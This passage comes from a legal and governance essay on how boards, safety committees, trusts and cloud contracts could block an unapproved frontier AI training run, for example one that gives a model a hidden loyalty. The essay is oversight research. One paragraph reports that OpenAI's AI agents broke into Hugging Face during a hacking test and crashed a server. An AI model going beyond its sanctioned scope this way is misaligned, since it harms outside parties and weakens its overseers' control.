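Section 4A-202 covers wire transfers. A bank and its customer may agree on a security procedure, such as a set of codes. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order that passes can bind the customer even if nobody authorised it. This resembles the way cloud providers treat a valid login. But the bank must also have followed any written instruction from the customer restricting the orders it may accept. Examples in the official commentary include a cap on the amount and a limit on who may receive the money. If the bank ignored such a restriction, correct codes aren't enough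 to bind the customer, and the bank must show that the order was authorised under ordinary agency law.

The restriction has to reach the bank in time for it to act, and the bank may ignore one that conflicts with its written agreement with the customer. If cloud contracts worked the same way, a letter from a safety committee on the morning of a training run might arrive too late or conflict with the lab's signed contract.

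### Can the duty extend to cloud providers?

None of these rulings or statutes concerns a company that rents out computers, so applying them to the unapproved run means arguing by analogy.

Philipp strengthened the English-law analogy between banks and cloud providers. Leggatt treated the bank's duty as combining agency law with the ordinary duty of reasonable care that any business owes when it supplies a service. A cloud provider also supplies a service and takes orders from its customer's agents.

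A provider would have good defences, though. A bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment and can decline one order while carrying out the rest, whereas a provider that has handed over a whole cluster may receive no order for an individual run. The provider's contract may also exclude the duty. Leggatt accepted that express wording could authorise a bank to follow instructions that the agent had no authority to give, and the AWS term that makes customers responsible for activity they didn't authorise looks like such wording. In *Nigeria v JP Morgan* (2019), however, the Court of Appeal held that the bank's terms did not exclude the duty. Even so, a lab suing under a typical cloud contract would be taking a considerable risk.

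The lab might also recover very little. Daiwa had to compensate Singularis for money that had left Singularis's account. After an unapproved run, the lab could object to paying the rent for the machines and perhaps claim the cost of retraining the model. It couldn't recover damages for the harm a secret loyalty in the model did to everyone else, even if that harm was enormous. And the case would come long after the run. The liquidators sued Daiwa five years after the payments, once Al Sanea no longer controlled the company.

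### What would put the provider on notice

In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1989), a case about a solicitor who gambled away his firm's money, the Court of Appeal described the threshold for questioning an order as a serious or real possibility of fraud, even if fraud was not the most likely explanation. Unease alone is not enough, and a bank doesn't have to act as an amateur detective.

The amount at stake, the urgency, any unusual features and the ease of asking questions all affect what is reasonable. These factors counted against Daiwa because it handled few payments for Singularis and had time to read the documents. A provider that rents whole data centres to a few labs is more like Daiwa than like a high-street bank, since it can easily telephone a customer that pays it a billion dollars a month. But each lab may start thousands of jobs, and very large training runs are a normal part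 of its business.

A letter from the chair of the safety committee would be the clearest warning, especially if it identified the run and said the required approval was missing. In Philipp, for comparison, Barclays froze Mrs Philipp's account immediately when the police told the bank that fraudsters had compromised it. A report from one of the lab's engineers that the chief executive had ordered staff to hide the run from the committee might also be enough, as might a series of changing explanations like the ones Daiwa received. An anonymous rumour online would probably cause only unease.

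A missing signature would put the provider on notice only if the provider knew that the run needed one. Under the reasoning in the Ukrainian case, publishing the training policy on the lab's website probably wouldn't establish that knowledge, and neither would the copy in the provider's file on its own.

### When nobody is stealing

Under the English rule, the chief executive's possible motives for the unapproved run lead to different results.

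An executive who builds a secretly loyal model uses the lab's property for private ends and hides this from the board. This exceeds the executive's authority even if no money leaves the company. Leggatt discussed what seems a fairly close parallel, *Hambro v Burnand* (1904), in which an agent issued an insurance policy in his principals' names to help a failing company in which he had a personal stake. In Leggatt's view, the agent exceeded his actual authority, although the principals were bound because the people he dealt with had no reason to suspect him.

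An executive who is in a hurry or sincerely disagrees may be acting honestly in what seem to be the lab's interests, in which case Leggatt's principle about dishonest agents doesn't apply. The breach then affects authority only if the board made the committee's approval a limit on the executive's powers rather than a rule of conduct. If it did, the order is unauthorised whatever the motive. The Restatement leads to a similar result because it gives an agent actual authority only when the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. An executive who knows that the board requires approval would struggle to claim that belief.

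A provider that had reason to think the executive was breaking such a limit would probably lose the protection of apparent authority, and might also lose its payment for the run. It would be harder to argue that the provider had a duty to stop and check, because Leggatt described that duty in terms of suspected fraud. A court would have to extend that duty to honest breaches of a company's internal rules, and none of these cases does that.

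### Whom the provider should ask

Daiwa put its questions about the $180 million to the people who wanted the money moved. Simmons & Simmons' *A bank's duty to spot misappropriation by a company director* (2019) advises banks to question other people at the company when a suspicious order comes from its dominant figure, and to keep a record of the checks.

A cloud provider would do best to ask the chair of the safety committee or another independent director. The lab's general counsel is a weaker choice if they report to the chief executive. The provider should collect these contact details when it signs the contract, because the chief executive's office could supply a misleading name during a dispute. It should also ask a narrow factual question, such as whether the committee approved the training run, to avoid debating the merits of the training policy.

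A provider is safer holding the job while it waits for an answer than refusing it outright. A bank that is on inquiry must not act until it has checked, so a short delay to check breaks no duty to its customer. If the warning was too weak to justify a check, the delay may be a breach. The New Zealand case *Westpac v MAP & Associates* (2011) illustrates the greater risk of refusing. Westpac refused a payment because it believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. The court held that even a reasonable belief was no defence, because there was no evidence of actual wrongdoing. A provider that refused an authorised run because of a mistaken letter could be in the same position.

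If the provider asks and the full board supports the chief executive, the order becomes the lab's own, as long as the board has the power to approve the run. The provider must then normally carry it out, however reckless the run may be. As Leggatt put it, a bank need not concern itself with "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions". The provider could still refuse to do something illegal. A company's constitution may also prevent the board from overriding a committee, as the next section explains.

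Approval by a company's owner or board doesn't always make an order valid. Daiwa argued that Al Sanea, as sole shareholder, could approve his own payments. The trial judge disagreed because Al Sanea must have known that Singularis was close to insolvency, and so he had to protect its creditors. That exception would rarely apply to the board of a solvent lab. If the chief executive had deceived the board, the provider would still hold a resolution that looked valid. It would have little reason to doubt the resolution and could rely on it, whatever the deception did to the chief executive's own authority.

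Overseers outside the lab are in a weaker position than the committee. In *JP SPC 4 v Royal Bank of Scotland International* (2022), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some British territories and Commonwealth countries, held that a bank owed no Quincecare duty to the people who ultimately owned the money in an account, because they were not its customers. A regulator, auditor or trustee could still put the provider on notice by letter, but if the provider ignored it, only the lab could sue for breach of the Quincecare duty.

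### Agreeing in advance to refuse

A contract that required the provider to refuse certain jobs would remove much of this uncertainty. Leggatt noted that a bank could expressly agree not to follow an order if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had tricked the customer into giving it. The court would not impose that obligation without such a term.

Barclays had a weaker version in its standard terms, which allowed it to refuse a payment it reasonably thought was connected to fraud. After the police warning, Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000, and Barclays refused. Leggatt observed that without this term she might have been able to sue the bank if its refusal had caused her a loss. But the term gave Barclays only a right to refuse, so she couldn't use it to complain about the payments it had already made.

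A lab's contract could go further and forbid the provider to start any training run above a certain size without the safety committee's signature. The provider would only have to check the run's size and the signature, so its duty to refuse wouldn't depend on whether the chief executive was dishonest. This would work like the written restrictions in section 4A-202, but that section applies only to payment orders, so the contract itself would have to create the duty.

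The term would also have to specify who can lift the restriction. If any authorised officer can withdraw it on the customer's behalf, the chief executive could cancel the signature requirement and order the run the same day.

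## A board overruling its chief executive: OpenAI in 2023 and after its 2025 restructuring

A board can stop its chief executive from lifting such a restriction, and it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board used its legal power to do the latter in November 2023, but within five days it agreed to take him back.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board controlled both organisations, and investors in the subsidiary had no vote on the board's members. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company.

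On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board and removed Brockman as its chair. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

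Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and its exclusive cloud provider. Fortune (2026) puts Microsoft's total investment at $13.8 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

On the Friday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company remained committed to OpenAI and to Mira Murati, the interim chief executive. After talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board,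 which kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

Forbes reported that weekend, citing an unnamed source, that some investors hoped Microsoft would also withhold computing credits to put pressure on the board. Microsoft's documented steps concerned jobs, and none interfered with OpenAI's use of Microsoft's computers.

Legally, the dismissal ended Altman's actual authority immediately, and after the public announcement no supplier could reasonably believe he could still act for OpenAI. If he had ordered a training run the next day, Microsoft could have refused it. But the board couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

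A board that objects to one training run can remove the chief executive's power to order it without dismissing anyone. The staff would probably tolerate this more easily than a dismissal, although they could still threaten to leave if they strongly supported the run.

### How Delaware law divides power inside a company

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation filed with the state to form the company) provides otherwise. Under section 142, officers have the duties that the company's bylaws or a board resolution give them. A board can therefore limit what its chief executive may order.

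Section 141(c) lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The exceptions include changing the bylaws and approving matters that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers. A board could give its safety committee the power to approve training runs and write to the cloud provider in the company's name. The committee's decisions would then count as the company's without a vote by the full board. By default, though, the full board could take the power back at its next meeting.

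The difficulty of removing a limit on the chief executive depends on whether the board puts it in a resolution, the bylaws or the charter. A majority of directors can repeal a resolution at a single meeting. Shareholders can change a bylaw, and so can the board if the charter allows it. Changing the charter normally requires a board vote, a shareholder vote and a public filing. The charter can also require a larger majority or the consent of the holders of a particular class of shares.

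A company can also restrict itself by contract. Delaware added section 122(18) to the statute in 2024, after a judge ruled that an investment bank's shareholder agreement had given its founder too much control over the board's decisions. The new section lets a company promise not to take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body. That person or body can be an outsider, but the company must make the promise to a current or prospective shareholder, and the promise can't contradict the charter. A signature requirement in a cloud rental contract probably wouldn't need this section, because it would be an ordinary commercial term with a supplier.

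### Sending the resolution to the provider

Banks often require a certified copy of a board resolution when a company opens an account. The resolution lists who may sign for the company and sometimes up to what amount. A cloud provider could keep a similar document on file.

To prevent the unapproved run, the board would resolve that no officer may order a training run above a stated size without the safety committee's written approval, and that no officer may withdraw or change this limit. The committee's chair would then send a certified copy of the resolution, with contact details for the committee's members, to the address for legal notices in the rental contract.

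After that, the provider would know that the chief executive can't order a large run alone, so it couldn't rely on the chief executive's apparent authority to start one. The chief executive would still have apparent authority over everything else, such as renting more processors or starting small jobs, so the lab's ordinary work could continue.

Officers are barred from withdrawing the limit, so if the chief executive told a provider that the board had changed its mind, the provider would have reason to insist on a new resolution or a letter from the committee. The company secretary, who normally certifies resolutions, often reports to the executives, so the provider should also confirm any repeal with the committee's chair.

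The resolution's weakness is that it can't change the rental contract. If the contract makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its login, as AWS's standard terms do, the provider could still demand payment for a run it knew the committee hadn't approved. The resolution makes it much safer for the provider to refuse such a run, but it doesn't oblige the provider to check for a signature. The committee could insist on a refusal only if the provider had agreed to a contract term requiring one.

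### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance its stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company at closing and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent.

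The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for commitments. California's are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit. Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

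Both agreements keep the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it and is barred from being a director of OpenAI Group. He may observe all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security matters, they must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

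The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

The committee's power to halt a training run is less certain. The memorandum gives it oversight of safety processes and practices in model development, which includes training, as well as in deployment. It also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions in this area. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee, including control over safety procedures. However, oversight of processes doesn't clearly include a right to approve each run, and neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary mentions training runs. The memorandum defines the approval right by reference to OpenAI's earlier practice,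 which is hard for outsiders to know. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the September 2024 document setting out the committee's powers is not public. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring.

I think the committee can reasonably claim the power to stop a training run on safety grounds, but a chief executive could dispute that long enough to finish the run. The committee's power over releases might come too late, because a lab can use a new model internally before releasing it, including to help build the next one. The scenario Forethought fears most begins with internal use.

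Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary gives the committee a way to instruct a cloud provider. The provider's customer is presumably OpenAI Group or one of its subsidiaries, and the committee belongs to a different legal entity. OpenAI Group's board can't delegate its powers to the committee under section 141(c), because Kolter isn't a director of OpenAI Group. This may be why the memorandum instead uses a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which section 122(18) allows because the Foundation is a shareholder.

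If OpenAI Group started a run that the committee had refused to approve, the Foundation could sue OpenAI Group for breach of that contract. The provider isn't a party to the contract, and the breach wouldn't by itself remove the chief executive's authority over the provider. To remove that authority, OpenAI Group's own board would have to make the committee's approval a limit on its officers and send the resolution to every provider OpenAI uses. OpenAI now uses several, since Microsoft is no longer its exclusive provider.

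### How the committee worked in 2026

The best public evidence about the committee comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused other delays. He said that OpenAI had not resisted. This suggests that executives take the committee seriously, although this account comes only from its chair and all his examples seem to concern releases.

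The committee's role in decisions about running jobs is much less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

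A committee can't object to a training run it doesn't know about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. One remedy is internal audit, a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a team review release decisions, access controls and the ways executives can override them. It cites a 2024 analysis by Schuett, who warned that auditors may find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led organisations. To detect the unapproved run, an auditor would need to see the job queue as well as the committee's list of approvals.

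The boards' membership has also changed. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both sit on the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and their banks are OpenAI customers. In September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

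The memorandum required that by late October 2026 the Foundation have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not also serve on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano would meet this requirement if he stays off that board.

### What the attorneys general can do

California's memorandum mainly gives its attorney general information, and none of the terms below includes a veto. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, or a reduction in the Foundation's own rights. It must also give advance notice, with no minimum period, of any material change to the safety committee's authority. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract containing the committee's approval right, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

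California's attorney general can take disputes about the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Either attorney general could sue if the Foundation's directors neglected their duties. According to Not For Private Gain, this would include a case in which the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

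Few others can sue over a public benefit corporation's public purpose. Delaware's statute gives members of the public no claim against the directors. Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, lost his lawsuit accusing it of betraying its mission (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*).

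An attorney general might be able to stop a cloud provider indirectly, by winning a court order against OpenAI. US injunctions generally also bind anyone who has notice of the order and knowingly helps a party disobey it. If a court ordered OpenAI to halt a training run and the attorney general sent the order to the provider, the provider would risk contempt of court by continuing the run. A court can issue a temporary order within days, but the attorney general would first have to learn of the run and persuade a judge that it broke a legal duty.

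### What Anthropic's trust can appoint, learn and veto

Anthropic is a single company, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic, only shareholders may elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so the Trust's power comes from holding a special class of stock, called Class T.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board but has no vote on other shareholder matters. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but the directors it elects could if they had enough votes.

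The directors elected by the Trust may not have had enough votes to stop a training run in October 2026. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats at that time. The Trust elected four of the directors, but one of those seats was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, the president, and one elected by investors. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided the vote if the three directors elected by the Trust had tried to stop a training run and the other three had opposed them. The Trust could prevent such a tie by filling the vacancy.

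The Trust has a right to advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This notice might not help with the unapproved run, which the chief executive orders without asking the board. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the Trust elected. The board could give this committee the power to approve training runs and notify providers.

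The powers Anthropic has described don't let the Trust veto a training run or instruct a cloud provider. To stop a run, the Trust would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then pass a resolution and send it to the provider. The Trust probably couldn't sue under section 367 on its own, because it owns a single share with no economic rights.

### Whether a new board could undo the limit

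A resolution lasts only as long as a majority of the board supports it. If the chief executive's allies can replace the directors, the new board can repeal the resolution and notify the provider, which would then have to accept the chief executive's orders again. In 2023 replacing the directors didn't require a shareholder vote, because those who had dismissed Altman agreed to a new board under pressure from staff and investors.

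OpenAI Group's shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Only the Foundation can appoint replacements. At the October 2025 percentages, if the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to be voted for it. The other shareholders couldn't reach that without Microsoft, which gives one of OpenAI's cloud providers considerable influence over removals.

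At Anthropic, the chief executive can't remove the directors the Trust elects. But after the share sale, the seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust. Under the charter that applied before the sale, loops found no way for other shareholders to overrule the Trust but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement contained one.

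Supporters of board oversight can reply that a lab could put the requirement for the committee's approval in its charter instead of an ordinary resolution, and require an outside body's consent to remove it. Even with a friendly board, a chief executive would then need a shareholder vote, the outside body's consent and a public filing to remove the requirement, which might take longer than the training run could be delayed.

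OpenAI already has part of this protection. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines, change its mission or weaken the Foundation's special shares. If OpenAI Group wrote the limit on its officers into those guidelines, its board could no longer remove the limit without the Foundation's consent. But in October 2025 seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so mostly the same people would request consent and grant it. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors can keep the two roles apart. An outside consent right is much stronger if the people who hold it have no seat on the company's board, as is the case with Anthropic's Trust.

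No charter could have stopped OpenAI's employees from threatening to leave in 2023, and staff could put the same pressure on whoever holds a consent right. A charter limit would still have mattered to the provider, because a new board could not have removed it with a private vote and a letter, and the provider could have checked the state's records to see whether it was still in force.

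## Outsiders who can enforce a contract: the EU's standard clauses for data transfers

A limit in a lab's charter affects whose orders the provider may accept, but it doesn't give anyone outside the lab a claim against the provider, whereas a contract can. AWS, Microsoft and Google exclude third-party rights from their standard agreements, but for personal data leaving the European Union, all three offer terms that millions of people who aren't parties to the contract can enforce against them.

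### How the clauses work

EU data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data stays protected. Companies often meet this condition by signing a contract with the recipient that includes the European Commission's standard clauses, set out in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). US companies that have joined the 2023 EU–US Data Privacy Framework no longer need these clauses, though many keep them as a fallback.

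The clauses come in four versions, called modules. Module Two covers the ordinary cloud case, in which one company decides how to use the data and another handles it on that company's behalf. If a German hospital stored patient records with an American cloud provider, the hospital would be the "data exporter" and the provider the "data importer".

Under Clause 3, the patients can enforce the contract against either company as third-party beneficiaries, with some listed exceptions, without having to sign anything. They can sue in the country where they live, have a non-profit organisation represent them, and claim compensation for financial or other harm. If the provider caused the harm, the patients can still claim from the hospital, which can then recover the money from the provider.

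The two companies can't negotiate these rights away. Clause 2 lets them choose a module, fill in the details and add other terms, but only if the additions don't contradict the clauses or reduce individuals' rights. Under Clause 5, the clauses override any conflicting agreement between the companies, including a later one, so a general exclusion of third-party rights elsewhere in the cloud contract has no effect on Clause 3. If the companies deleted Clause 3, they would no longer be using the Commission's text and could lose their legal basis for sending the data.

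The contract must also use the law of a country that allows third-party rights. Irish law generally didn't, so in 2021 Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, made regulations to let individuals enforce the clauses.

### Which promises an individual can enforce

Clause 3 excludes some of the contract, mostly duties that the two companies owe only to each other. Under Module Two, a cloud provider's main duties are covered or excluded as follows.

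| The provider's duty | Can an individual enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Handle the data only on the customer's documented instructions | Yes |
| Tell the customer if it can't follow an instruction | No |
| Keep records of what it does with the data | Yes |
| Answer the customer's questions and allow audits | No |
| Put equivalent duties and rights into contracts with subcontractors | Yes |
| Cooperate with the data protection authority | No |

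The duty to follow only documented instructions protects patients from the provider. If the provider used patients' records for its own advertising without the hospital's instruction, the patients could sue. But if the hospital gave a harmful instruction in writing, the provider could obey it without breaching this duty. In the unapproved run, the chief executive's written order looks like a documented instruction from the customer, so copying this duty into a lab's rental contract would not stop the run.

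The duty to warn about unlawful instructions doesn't help much either. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a company that handles data for a customer to tell the customer immediately if an instruction seems to break data protection law. Module Two requires the provider to warn the customer only if it can't follow an instruction, and doesn't mention unlawful instructions. Module Four, which covers European companies that handle data for foreign customers, does mention them. Individuals can't enforce the warning duty in either module, and the warning goes to the customer that gave the instruction. If a provider had a similar duty to a lab, it would probably send its warning to the chief executive's staff.

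A less prominent term, Clause 9(e), comes much closer to an enforcement right. Suppose the hospital's provider hires a subcontractor to store the records. The provider must include a term in the subcontract that lets the hospital end it and order the subcontractor to erase or return the data if the provider disappears, ceases to exist or becomes insolvent. The hospital can then give the subcontractor a binding order even though it never signed the subcontract. Insolvency is also a fairly objective trigger, like a missing signature.

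### Whether anyone has used these rights

No published judgment appears to record an individual enforcing Clause 3. The nearest case is *Bindl v Commission*, which the EU's General Court decided in January 2025. According to Goodwin's *EU Court Orders Damages for the Unlawful Transfer of Personal Data* (2025), a man registered for a conference on a European Commission website by signing in with Facebook, and the site sent his IP address to Facebook's parent company in the United States. Mondaq's *Bindl v Commission* reports that the court ordered the Commission to pay him €400.

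The Commission lost because it had no safeguard, such as the standard clauses, in place for the transfer, so the case did not involve a breach of contract. The court also applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, whose rules closely match the GDPR's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner behind the best-known litigation over an earlier version of the clauses, didn't sue on the contract either. He complained about Facebook to Ireland's data protection regulator, and that complaint brought the dispute to the EU's highest court in 2020. A complaint costs little, and a lawsuit over one person's data may yield only a few hundred euros. People also rarely find out what a cloud company has done with their data.

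An overseer with a budget and a single task would have more reason to sue. Still, the lack of cases means there is no evidence that Clause 3 has changed how cloud companies behave.

### The American law of third-party beneficiaries

American courts began to let outsiders enforce contracts in the nineteenth century. In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), Holly owed Lawrence $300. Holly lent $300 to Fox, who promised to pay it to Lawrence the next day. Fox didn't pay, and New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him, although Lawrence had taken no part in the agreement.

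The modern rule is in section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. It distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from incidental ones, who can't. An outsider is an intended beneficiary if a right to sue fits the parties' intentions and either keeping the promise will pay off a debt owed to the outsider, as in Fox's case, or the circumstances show that the person who obtained the promise wanted the outsider to benefit from it.

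*Goonewardene v ADP* (2019) shows how an outsider to a service contract can fail this kind of test. An employee who said she had been underpaid sued the payroll company that her employer had hired. Accurate payroll helps employees, but the California Supreme Court held that she couldn't sue on the contract, because her employer had made it mainly for its own benefit. A court could likewise find that a lab rents computers mainly for its own benefit. An overseer's case would be harder still, because it gains nothing for itself when a training job is put on hold. The contract should therefore state expressly that the overseer may enforce the provider's promise.

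Under Section 309, the overseer can't enforce the contract if it was never valid, or if the provider's duty has ended because the lab seriously failed to perform its side. The provider generally can't use unrelated complaints against the lab as a defence.

Under Section 311, the lab and the provider can normally amend or cancel the promise until the overseer sues to enforce it, relies on it significantly, or accepts it at the request of either of them. The contract can also forbid changes from the start.

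### The English statute

English courts kept the older rule for much longer. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant had sold his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week. The nephew stopped after one payment. The widow could sue only because she was administering her husband's estate, which inherited his rights under the contract. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep paying because damages would have been inadequate.

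The UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* changed the rule. Section 1 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly says they can, and sometimes if the term purports to benefit them. An express right suits an overseer better because the term doesn't have to benefit them. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet, so a lab could name a trust it was still setting up. An outsider who wins can get any remedy that a party could, including an injunction.

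Under section 6, an outsider can't use the Act to enforce a company's constitution, or to enforce an employment contract against an employee. A trustee therefore couldn't use it to enforce a training policy that a lab wrote into its chief executive's employment contract, but could use it to enforce a promise in the cloud contract.

Under section 2, the parties usually need an outsider's consent to change a term that the outsider has accepted or relied on. Reliance counts only if the provider knew of it or should have foreseen it. But the contract can replace these rules, and cloud providers often reserve a power to revise their terms by posting a new version online. A provider might argue that this power removes the need for the outsider's consent.

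Section 3 creates a less obvious weakness by letting the provider use defences against the outsider that it could have used against the lab. If the chief executive had told the provider to ignore the signature requirement, the provider might argue that the lab had waived it. The Act allows the contract to rule out such defences, and a lab that wants an overseer to succeed should rule them out.

### Whether a federal court would hear the case

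A valid contractual right doesn't guarantee access to a US federal court. Article III of the Constitution limits those courts to real disputes, and they require every plaintiff to have standing, meaning an injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made this requirement stricter. A harm that is neither physical nor financial now counts only if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised. In that case, a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Bryant (2026), in *"Concrete Harm" or Wet Cement?*, explains that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to others had standing to sue over the inaccuracy. The other 6,332 also had a legal right to accurate files, but the court decided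 that an error that stayed in the agency's files had not concretely harmed them.

Federal judges now disagree about whether a broken contract is enough by itself. According to Bryant, two regional appeals courts, the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, accept that it is. The D.C. Circuit took that view before TransUnion, and a trial judge there followed it in 2024.

The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, disagrees. In *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), a hospital had given Google anonymised patient records to develop medical software. A former patient sued, partly because he believed the hospital had broken a contractual promise to protect his privacy. The court dismissed the case because he had not shown that the disclosure harmed him. Garmisa (2024) reported that trial judges in New York and Washington had rejected this reasoning within weeks of each other.

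Bryant sides with the Seventh Circuit, arguing that contracts and statutes both create purely legal rights, so it makes little sense to demand proof of harm only from people whose right comes from a statute. But if courts demanded proof of harm beyond the breach in contract cases too, Hessick (2021) argues in *Standing and Contracts*, many valid contracts would become unenforceable in federal court.

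The argument for accepting a breach without proof of loss as grounds to sue seems stronger. Courts have long awarded nominal damages, a token sum, to people who proved a breach but no loss, and judges applying TransUnion look to tradition. The outcome may also depend on where the overseer sues, because courts differ in how closely a new harm must match a traditional one. Wilson (2026), in *What Now?*, places the courts along a spectrum and prefers the relatively flexible approach of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware.

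Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, an overseer would struggle to show standing to sue. A trustee loses no money when a lab trains a disloyal model, and harm to the public isn't the trustee's own injury. The Dinerstein judgment allows a plaintiff to seek an injunction against future harm, but only if the plaintiff would suffer that harm.

State courts offer a way around this, because Article III doesn't apply to them, but their rules vary. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's constitution doesn't require a factual injury when the law gives someone a right to sue. A California appeals court required a concrete injury in a 2022 case about credit reports. Delaware's courts apply a test much like the federal one, but they treat it as a rule of judicial restraint. New York's highest court has said that nominal damages are always available for breach of contract, which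 makes New York a promising choice for an overseer.

If the provider moved the case from state to federal court and the federal court found no standing, it would normally have to send the case back, which would delay the overseer's claim but not end it. The contract could also send disputes to private arbitrators, whom Article III doesn't bind. Under the English Act, an outsider enforcing a term is generally bound by any arbitration clause that covers that term.

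### Agreements with the government

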